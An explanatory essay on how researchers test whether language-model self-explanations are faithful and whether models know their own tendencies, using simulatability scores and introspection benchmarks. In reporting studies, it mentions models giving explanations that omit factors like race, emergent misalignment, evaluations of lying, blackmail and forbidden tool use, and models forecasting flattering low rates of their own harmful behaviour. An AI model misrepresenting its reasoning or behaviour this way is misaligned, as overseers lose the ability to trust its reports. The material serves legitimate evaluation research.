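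Gemma's mistake looks quite different when we separate the two names. The table's first row is invented, and the second gives approximate figures from the investigation.

| Behaviour | Both causes present | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection (low income, bankruptcy) | 99% | 97% | 98% | 5% |
| Gemma's mistake (`max`, `min`) | 87% | 7% | 17% | 3% |

Either income or bankruptcy alone is enough for a rejection, whereas Gemma's mistake mostly occurs when both names are present. Only the column with neither cause shows that income and bankruptcy affect the decision.

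Testing every combination of facts soon becomes impractical. An application with 20 facts requires 20 tests to delete each fact alone, 190 to delete each pair and over a million to cover every set. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* suggests that researchers may have to search over sets of components, but says it isn't clear where to look. The officer can save some work by starting from an application that the model nearly always approves and adding one problem at a time. If adding the bankruptcy alone leads to rejection, the bankruptcy is sufficient for rejection in that application.

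A self-explanation can also narrow the search, since the officer can start with the facts it names. Suppose the model's explanation for rejecting this applicant is the bankruptcy, but it still rejects the applicant after the officer deletes the bankruptcy. The model would be wrong to predict an approval after the deletion, but the bankruptcy may still have played a part. Before calling the explanation unfaithful, the officer should therefore delete the bankruptcy again with the income raised. The best explanation would have been that either problem was enough for a rejection.

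## Measuring whether an explanation helps others predict the model

Editing an application can show whether one stated cause made a difference. But a self-explanation often includes several causes and how they balance, as in "The income is low for a loan of this size, and six years in the same job doesn't make up for it." Checking every part separately would take many edits, so researchers have also tested explanations as a whole. They give the explanation to a predictor, either a person or another language model, and ask what the target model will do in similar cases. Simulatability measures how well the predictor does. If the explanation describes how the target model decides, it should improve the predictions.

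### How the test works

The loan officer could run such a test on the bank's model in six steps:

1. The officer picks 200 real applications.
2. The model decides each one and explains its decision.
3. For each application, the officer finds a counterfactual, such as an applicant with the same job and payment record who earns £35,000 and wants a slightly larger loan.
4. A colleague reads the original application, the model's decision on it and the counterfactual, then guesses how the model will decide the counterfactual.
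5. The colleague reads the explanation as well and guesses again.
6. The model decides the counterfactuals, and the officer counts the correct guesses in each round.

The colleague has to guess what the model will do, even when they think it would be the wrong decision.

### Why there is a round without the explanation

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why it is misleading to skip the fourth step and count only the correct guesses made with the explanation. The predictor may be able to guess the answer from the question alone. It may also copy the answer from the explanation, because predictors at that time guessed the answer to the same question that the explanation was about. In one example, the question was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the explanation was "if you are running too hard, you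 are likely to be exhausted". Anyone could pick "exhaustion" from the list of options using the explanation alone.

To deal with the first problem, Hase and colleagues subtracted the predictor's accuracy without the explanation. For the second, they had the predictor guess from the explanation alone, which showed whether the explanation gave the answer away. They then calculated

(average gain when it gives the answer away + average gain when it does not) / 2

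Adjusting for explanations that give the answer away changed the results a lot. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a predictor given one system's explanations guessed 93.7% of that system's answers correctly, but the adjusted score was −15.8 percentage points. The explanations that didn't give the answer away tended to mislead the predictor, and the high accuracy had hidden this.

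Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked people to predict answers to new questions instead, which makes copying harder. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it isn't. The researchers measured precision, the share of new questions on which readers' expectations were right, leaving out questions the explanation didn't settle. For yes-or-no questions, precision averaged about 80%. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it.

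However, the 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues ran no round without them. Guessing at random would give 50%, but readers who saw only GPT-4's first answer might have reached 75% or even 80%.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues brought back the round without explanations and kept the new questions. They call their score normalized simulatability gain:

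(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the officer's colleague is right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the score is

(0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30

In a plain summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe the score as the share of the gap between the colleague's initial accuracy and perfect prediction that the explanations close. Here, the explanations close 9 of the 30 percentage points.

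The division adjusts for easy cases, where there is little left to improve. A rise from 90% to 93% also scores 0.30. A score of 1 means that the explanations made prediction perfect, and 0 means that they made no difference. Negative scores mean that they made prediction worse, and have no fixed lower limit. A fall from 70% to 61% scores −0.30, but an equal fall from 90% to 81% scores −0.90. The score also becomes unstable when accuracy in the first round is very high. If the colleague gets 190 of 200 guesses right without explanations, one more correct guess in the second round raises the score by 0.10.

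The score also depends on what the predictor sees in the first round. Mayne and colleagues ran a comparison on six Qwen models in which the first-round predictor saw only the counterfactual, without the target's answer to the original question. The smallest model had the smallest gain under the usual method but the largest under this one. It chose the same one of two possible answers almost every time, so a predictor learned a lot from seeing one of its answers.

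### Results for 18 models

The main experiment covered 18 models available in January 2026, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models chose between two options in each case, using seven datasets. Six contained records about people, from which the models predicted heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee would leave, or whether a bank customer would open a deposit account. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of a question and a counterfactual from each dataset. Five models served as predictors, four of which were among the 18.

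For all 18 models, explanations improved predictions on average. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

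| Target model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

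Within the Qwen family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but there was no such trend among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason for longer made little or no difference.

The last column counts an explanation as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong with it, even if they would have been wrong without it too. The share therefore doesn't measure how often explanations turned right guesses into wrong ones. Some of the cases are still striking, such as the traffic dilemma in which GPT-5.2 abandoned its principle of not swerving. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It made the opposite prediction for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, hours, education and age group. Race and marital status both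 changed, and the model answered only once for each woman, so we can't tell whether race, divorce or chance made the difference. But the explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so predictors couldn't have learned from it that either might matter.

This doesn't seem to be the usual pattern. In the income dataset, highly misleading explanations were about equally common whether or not the counterfactual changed the person's race, sex or age. In the breast cancer dataset, they were 1.8 times as common when the counterfactual changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures occur because the reasoning is hard to put into words, and that few come from an attempt to hide social bias.

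The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Across all models, explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the target was highly confident, 10.2 when it was moderately confident and 4.5 when it had little confidence. Yet the most confident answers were no more likely to be correct. Stated confidence could therefore help the officer decide which explanations to rely on, even if it is a poor guide to whether the decisions are good. The pattern was consistent for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models but not for the smaller open ones.

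### Randomness in the model's answers

If the bank's model rejects a counterfactual application in 70% of runs, even a colleague who knows this can do no better than guess "Reject" and be right 70% of the time. So no explanation can raise the score to 1 when the model's decisions are partly random.

Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit by running two models many times on every counterfactual and calculating the score of an ideal predictor, which always guesses the model's most common answer. It would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the real scores were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The rest has other causes, such as bad explanations or predictors that make poor use of good ones.

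A test that runs each case once also can't confirm an honest report of randomness. In one dilemma where the options differed only in the victims' gender, GPT-5.2 explained that it had chosen "arbitrarily". Someone would have to run the dilemma many times to check whether the choices vary. The officer could do the same for loans by asking the colleague to predict a rejection rate and comparing it with the rate over a hundred runs.

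### People as predictors

Most of these predictors are language models because people are slow and expensive. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 student volunteers. The students saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation also shown.

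Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of only about 5%. With 700 guesses in each round, that is about 14 more correct guesses, a difference chance could easily produce. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from seeing the questions a second time. Even so, the result is worrying for a bank that wants to show its staff explanations, because the staff might become much surer of their predictions without becoming much better at them.

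Comments from the students show how an explanation can help or distract. One student used a statement about free school lunch programmes to predict the answer to a question about school lunches. Another read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use the second comment as an example of persuasive details that don't determine the model's next answer.

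Language models seemed to benefit far more in the same study. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the predictor and 15 when GPT-4.1 was. However, these models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, while the students had to guess every time. The table shows how this affected one set of results, in which GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers with and without GPT-4's written reasoning.

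| GPT-4.1's predictions | Without the reasoning | With the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it guessed | 59.1% | 79.9% |
| Guesses that were correct | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| Correct out of all questions | 48.8% | 69.3% |

The last row rises by 20.5 points, mostly because GPT-4.1 guessed more often. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 79%, a gain half as large. The explanations did help, but the published gains don't show that language models learn ten times as much from them as people do.

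### Strong and weak predictors

A weak predictor can gain more from an explanation because it makes more mistakes without one. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. As a share of each predictor's error rate without explanations, the gains were 34% and 23%, so the difference is proportionally smaller but doesn't disappear.

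The five predictors agreed more about which targets gave the most useful explanations. They scored 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The officer can therefore trust a comparison of two models more than a single score, if the same predictors tested both. A score means little without the name of the predictor, and an explanation can even help a weak predictor while misleading a strong one.

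The best choice of predictor depends on what the officer wants to know. If the bank plans to give explanations to its staff, its staff should do the predicting. If the officer wants to know how much information about the model an explanation contains, a strong predictor is better, because a weak one may overlook some of that information and may also benefit from general advice about lending that a stronger predictor wouldn't need.

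### Choosing the counterfactuals

Suppose a model rejects an invented loan applicant and gives low income as its reason. If a loan officer then asks about the same person with £1,000 more income, nearly any predictor would guess another rejection, even without the explanation. If the officer asks instead about a retired couple who want to buy a boat, the explanation would hardly help. An explanation can therefore look useless because the test case is too similar to the original or too different from it.

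Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed from the original in at most two facts as counterfactuals. When they allowed up to five differences for one of the models, the normalized gain fell steadily as the number of differences grew, as we would expect if an explanation describes how the model treats cases like the one it has just decided. Because of this drop, a test with very close counterfactuals can't support a claim about how the model treats applicants in general.

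More distant cases cause another problem, which Chen and colleagues illustrate with the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks". A reader would predict that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. But if the model doesn't classify pigs as omnivores, it may answer no, which makes the reader's prediction wrong without contradicting the explanation.

The students' results also depended more on the type of follow-up question than on the explanations. When the follow-up changed a word such as "all" to "some", they were right 82% of the time without an explanation and 84% with one. When it reversed an assumption behind the original question, they were right 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, which is worse than tossing a coin. In one question of that type, GPT-4 had answered that you can't use Dustin Hoffman's Oscars as bowling pins, because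 they have the wrong shape and weight and would probably get damaged. The follow-up supposed that the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. They might still get damaged, so students couldn't tell from the explanation how GPT-4 would answer.

Real records avoid some of the impossible cases that editing can produce. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one fact at a time, it described a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. But facts in real records tend to be correlated, so a false explanation can still help people predict the model. If the bank's model rejects more people from a poorer postcode only because of their incomes, an explanation that attributes the rejections to postcode would still help a colleague predict its decisions, as long as the counterfactuals change postcode and income together. Pairs that differ only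 in postcode would show that the explanation is false.

The results may also be worse outside structured records. Mayne and colleagues tried their method on written questions that test for social bias, such as whether the professor or the truck driver is incompetent. The normalized gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. A loan application with a covering letter partly resembles both kinds of test, so the bank can't assume either result applies.

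### What an average hides

In the worked case, accuracy could rise from 70% to 79% in very different ways. Explanations might correct 9 of every 100 guesses and spoil none, or correct 25 and spoil 16. The score would be 0.30 either way, but in the second case a colleague who relied on the explanations would have been misled about 16 applicants whom they had judged correctly before. The officer should report how many guesses the explanations corrected and how many they spoiled.

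Averages over different kinds of questions can also hide failures. The normalized gain across all 18 models was 42.8% for the diabetes records and only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% across all seven datasets but −30.4% on the dilemmas, so its explanations made predictors clearly worse there. All four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores on the dilemmas.

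Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not be enough assurance when safety depends on the worst cases. The bank should therefore score groups such as the self-employed separately here too.

### What the reader learns and what the model understands

The obvious objection is that the score measures what the reader learns, not what the model understands. A trainee who knows nothing about lending could learn from the model's explanations that banks care about income, and get much better at predicting the model. An experienced lender might learn nothing from the same explanations, even though the model's knowledge of itself is the same in both cases.

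*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, gives this objection some support. It tested three small models on questions about short passages. A predictor guessed each model's answer to another question about the same passage. When the predictor saw the reasoning that Llama 3 8B had written before its first answer, its accuracy on Llama's answers rose by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning also raised its accuracy on the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama, and presumably came from the reasoning helping the predictor understand the passage.

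Some of the gain may even come from the copying that Hase and colleagues worried about. In one published example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning shown to the predictor already includes the point that the passage doesn't mention such an office.

Predictors can also learn from explanations that don't draw on a model's self-knowledge. Hong and Roth used a separate program that changes parts of the passage and records which sentence affects the model's answer most. Quoting this sentence improved predictions of Llama's answers by 16.9 points, while Llama's own explanations, written after it had answered, improved them by only 3.2. When another model rewrote the program's evidence in more fluent prose, the gain fell to 1.7, so the improvement did not come from good writing.

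It isn't clear whether reasoning written before an answer is generally more useful than an explanation written afterwards. Chen and colleagues (2023) found little difference. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen models' short explanations were more useful than their reasoning, which was about five times as long.

Explanations can also raise the score by correcting a predictor's bias. All five of Mayne and colleagues' predictors too often expected the target to change its answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, one of them wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% with them. The explanations may have helped by showing which facts mattered, but a firm tone might have had some of the same effect. Suppose 80 of 100 counterfactuals lead to the same decision as before, and the colleague wrongly expects a change in 30 of those 80. If confident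 explanations halve those mistakes, accuracy rises by 15 points even if the explanations don't identify a single cause. A colleague who always guessed "no change" would be right 80% of the time, so the officer should report that figure too.

Defenders of the test can reply that a reader can only get information from an explanation that contains it. Suppose the bank model's explanation is that it usually overlooks old missed payments when income is above £30,000. If the colleague can then predict its decisions on new applicants, the colleague has learned something true about how this model behaves, which even an experienced lender wouldn't have known. On this view, a high score is evidence for a tendency claim, at least about cases near the one explained, and it's better evidence when the predictor already knows the subject well.

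This reply seems right, but it doesn't establish the decision claim or the computation claim. Mayne and colleagues themselves distinguish whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning from whether it helped cause the answer, and they set out to measure only the first. Hong and Roth are more cautious and point out that an explanation can improve predictions even if the model made it up afterwards.

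The reply also doesn't show where the model got its information. The model might have inferred a likely rule from the application and its own decision, as any other model could. Mayne and colleagues found that the target model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour slightly better than other models' explanations did.

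## Testing whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider could

A model can forecast its own behaviour correctly without knowing anything specific to itself. Suppose the bank's model forecasts that it would reject 75% of students who ask for £15,000, and it does reject about that many. Most lenders turn down students who want large loans, so a model that had never seen this bank's system might have given the same figure. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's observers guessed what readers of a job application would report without having read the application themselves.

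The test compares the model's forecasts of its own behaviour with those of an outsider who has the same data. If the model's forecasts are more accurate, it has privileged access, meaning it can use information about itself that the outsider can't.

### Choosing the outsider

Researchers have used several comparisons, which the loan officer could copy.

| Comparison | In the loan case | Sign of self-knowledge |
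|---|---|---|
| The same question about AI in general | "What share of these students would a capable AI agent reject?" | The model's forecast about itself is closer to its behaviour |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves | Five other models each forecast their own rejection rates | The bank model's forecasts fit its behaviour better than theirs do |
| Other models' behaviour | Five other models decide the same applications | The bank model's forecasts fit its own decisions better than theirs |
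| A trained outsider | A second model trains on thousands of the bank model's decisions | The bank model still predicts itself better |

All of these tests need cases on which models differ. If the bank's model and another model agree on 80 of 100 applicants, the other model can predict the bank's model with 80% accuracy just by forecasting its own decisions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) show in *Masked by Consensus* that such agreement can hide information specific to one model. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly, then tried the same with a different model's activations. Over all questions, the model's own activations were hardly more useful, but the models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of them. On the rest, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and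 none for mathematics. The advantage on factual questions shows that some model-specific information exists, but not that a model can report it.

The outsider can be a simple classifier instead of a language model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a test in which a model sees sentences with labels that researchers computed from its own activations, then has to label new sentences. Earlier researchers had taken success as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do as well as the model or better using the words alone, before the model had processed them in context. When they chose labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

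### A rival trained on the same facts

The comparison with a trained outsider comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues. They count a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data gets the same question wrong. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" might fail this test. If the training data contained many corrections of the model's answers, another model could learn the same fact from them.

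Their main experiment went like this:

1. Llama 3.1 70B responds to prompts such as an unfinished list of animals, and the researchers record a property of each response, such as its second letter.
2. They fine-tune Llama on 30,000 questions of the form "If you were given this prompt, what would the second letter of your response be?"
3. They fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of facts about the tuned Llama.
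4. Both models predict Llama's responses to new kinds of prompt, without any written reasoning.

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, despite being the more capable model. The researchers also reversed the roles to check that ability didn't explain the gap. GPT-4o then predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while the trained Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy. More examples wouldn't have closed the first gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

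The models had trained only on their most likely responses, but their forecasts also reflected how likely the alternatives were. If a model continues a list with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should forecast a 70% chance that the word's second letter is "a". On this task, Llama's forecasts about itself were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while the forecasts of the model trained to predict Llama were off by 21.3.

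Binder and colleagues also took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fine-tuning included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept describing the old behaviour.

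The researchers suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then reports the property it was asked about. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally arrive at "Fuji" and answer "u". This would explain why the models failed on long responses, where they did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review they would write. A loan decision is one word, so it would be easier for the bank's model to predict.

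Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. This failure matters more to the loan officer because the decision claim is also about whether some feature of the input made a difference.

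Similarity between models could also explain the successes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports an argument that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself. The researchers who made this argument had compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. According to van Duijn and colleagues, a model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. If similarity explains the successes, a model very similar to the bank's could forecast the bank model's decisions nearly as well. Binder and colleagues' experiment can't rule this out, because the rival models came from different companies or generations.

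### Habits that came from training

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether a model can describe a habit that its training examples showed but did not name. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to choose the riskier of two gambles. The examples contained only choices, but the model afterwards described itself as risk-seeking. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) stresses that nobody had trained such models to report on themselves.

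General knowledge of AI assistants can't explain this result, because most assistants would describe themselves as cautious. The result therefore supports a tendency claim, but it doesn't establish privileged access by Binder and colleagues' definition, since anyone who read the training examples could have seen that they favoured risk.

A follow-up study comes closer to testing this. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it toxic in general, which a reader of the trivia might not expect. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause such a change and then on data known to reverse it. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage than before it or after the second.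 A fixed idea of how assistants behave wouldn't produce ratings that follow the behaviour in both directions. But a model that has begun to write hostile text may also write hostile text about itself, in which case its rating would be another symptom of the change.

Knowledge of one trained habit also doesn't guarantee knowledge of others. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* found that a very small change to a model's weights can produce this kind of self-description, and that the change is specific to one subject.

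### Strangers to Themselves

Betley's models described habits that researchers had deliberately strengthened. Blandfort and Pawar asked whether models know the tendencies they already have. They used nine evaluations of behaviour:

- changing a correct answer when the user objects;
- getting exam questions right;
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points;
- treating people differently by age, sex or race in decisions about loans, jobs or parole;
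- using a forbidden tool under pressure;
- lying under pressure;
- breaking an airline's rules for a demanding customer;
- passing such a customer to a human;
- blackmail, leaks and letting someone die in staged emergencies.

The twelve entries were six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning.

Each evaluation covers several conditions, such as exam subjects. The researchers measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each condition and correlated these rates with the model's forecasts. A model that gives the same forecast for every condition scores 0, because its forecasts don't indicate where the behaviour is more common. The table shows the average correlations.

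| What the forecaster was given | Forecast about itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models' forecasts about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | Not tested | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 with the same record) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models' forecasts about themselves) |

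More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself didn't. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance, so it is fair to conclude that the two questions work equally well. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour better than any of these forecasts, at +0.53, and this method doesn't require asking the model anything.

The researchers also checked whether a model's forecasts fitted its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. When a model was given the exact questions, its forecasts correlated +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. In an earlier round on separate data, six models each read the behavioural records of all six. They predicted behaviour equally well from their own record and from another model's.

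These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and *c* the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could reach given noise in the measurements. The share of the behaviour that is specific to the model is

1 − (r / c)²

If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 56%. It was only about 4% for exam accuracy, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. A model had the most to know about itself on the airline evaluation, yet the forecasts it made with the test material correlated only +0.11 with its behaviour. Forecasting was harder there, however, because the model saw only the start of a long exchange with the customer.

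The demographic evaluation, which involves single yes-or-no decisions, is closest to the bank's situation. About three quarters of the behaviour in that evaluation was model-specific. Models shown the exact questions scored +0.26, and they scored the same when asked about AI agents in general.

After the researchers allowed for the other models' average behaviour, forecasts based on the exact questions still added a correlation of +0.12, mainly from the demographic evaluation and from giving in to users. This could be a small sign of self-knowledge, but it could also reflect a better reading of the questions.

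### The flattering bias

Asking about "you" made forecasts more flattering but no more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

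The wording "would you" seems to prompt models to state a policy. In the earlier round, models forecast exactly 0% for themselves but a higher figure for AI agents in general in 27% of the pairs, and did the reverse in only 3%. If the loan officer asks "Would you reject someone because of their accent?", a confident "No" may only repeat the rule the model is supposed to follow.

The officer could instead ask about AI agents in general, but a less flattering answer isn't always more accurate. When models had only a description of the exam with points, their forecasts about themselves were 2 percentage points too low on average, while their forecasts about AI agents in general were 31 percentage points too high.

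Blandfort and Pawar compared the three frontier models with the smaller ones on four evaluations and found almost no difference in how well they forecast their own behaviour, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a modest advantage for the frontier models.

The researchers also fine-tuned four models to forecast how often they would answer "yes" to different kinds of question. Training improved the forecasts but also changed the models' behaviour. Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts after training correlated 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. The bank would therefore have to measure a tuned model's behaviour again before scoring its forecasts, since the old figures could make the model look more self-aware than it is.

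### Swapped explanations

Mayne and colleagues extended the outsider test from forecasts to explanations. They took a model's answer to a question, such as a patient's risk of heart disease, and replaced its explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Predictors from outside both families then guessed the first model's answers to similar cases, using either the original explanation or the replacement. The table gives the normalized simulatability gain, averaged over three models from each family.

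| Target family | Its own explanations | Other families' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Every family's own explanations were more useful, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. Some of the advantage may come from models having access to reasoning they wrote before answering. But the Gemma models, which don't write such reasoning, still had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

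The differences are also small in practice. If predictors are right 72% of the time without an explanation, an extra 4.3 points of normalized gain adds about one correct guess in a hundred (0.043 × 28). For the GPT-5 models, explanations from other model families provided 88% of the benefit.

Mayne and colleagues see the result as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. It is certainly evidence that the explanations contain model-specific information, but they could contain it without any introspection. Suppose training has led a model to give age a lot of weight when diagnosing heart disease. It will probably also cite age when it explains anyone else's diagnoses. Its explanations would then predict its behaviour better than an outsider's, even if it hadn't traced how it reached any particular answer. Researchers could test this by asking the model to explain the same answer twice, once as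 its own and once as another model's. If both explanations were equally useful for predicting the model, the advantage would come from its general tendencies in judging heart disease.

### Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues built a set of tests called Introspect-Bench, which requires no special training. The 796 questions are of four kinds, and the models have to answer the introspective ones without written reasoning:

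- forecast a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of their reply to a prompt;
- forecast which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it;
- identify which of five similar questions led to a reply they had written;
- write indirect clues from which a fresh copy of the same model can guess a secret word.

The researchers chose tasks on which different models give different replies, so that general knowledge would help less. Across the tests, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap of that size would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The clue game added little, because every model scored above 90%.

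The dilemmas gave the most interesting result. For each one, the researchers compared GPT-5.2's choices after reasoning with its forecasts of those choices and with its immediate choices. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. If *p* is the chance of choosing side A after reasoning and *q* is the forecast, the divergence is

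p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose a model chooses side A 80% of the time after reasoning and 50% of the time when it has to answer immediately. If it forecasts 70%, the divergence from its reasoned choices is 0.03 for the forecast and 0.19 for the immediate choices. GPT-5.2's actual forecasts were also much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were, so it wasn't simply reporting its first reaction.

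The other models in Introspect-Bench were a weaker comparison than those in Binder and colleagues' experiment, because nobody had trained them on the target model's behaviour. If the target predicts its own behaviour better than they do, it has information they lack, but they might catch up if given a thousand of its replies. The result also doesn't answer the argument about similar models.

### How far the results conflict

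The studies disagree partly because they asked about different things. Binder and colleagues asked about one response to one prompt, as did most of Introspect-Bench, while most of Blandfort and Pawar's questions were about rates over many situations. A model that processes a prompt may already have computed much of what it would reply, but no single prompt makes it compute a rate, such as how often it rejects self-employed people.

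Blandfort and Pawar tested this difference directly. They repeated Binder-style training on four models and then asked the same models about their tendencies.

| Model | Accuracy on single responses, before and after | Correlation for tendencies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
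| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Training greatly improved the models' predictions of single responses but hardly changed their knowledge of their general tendencies. The two abilities seem to be separate, so Binder and colleagues can be right about the first and Blandfort and Pawar about the second. For example, a bank's model might correctly predict its decision on one loan application but be wrong about its general lending habits.

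Even when Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact questions and had them forecast their behaviour on each one separately, which is close to the task in Introspect-Bench, the models had almost no advantage over outsiders. The choice of behaviour may explain some of the difference in results. A model has no reason to flatter itself when predicting the sixth word of a reply, but when asked whether it would lie or cheat, it may be inclined to deny it. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because models also had no advantage on the demographic evaluation, where Blandfort and Pawar found no flattering bias.

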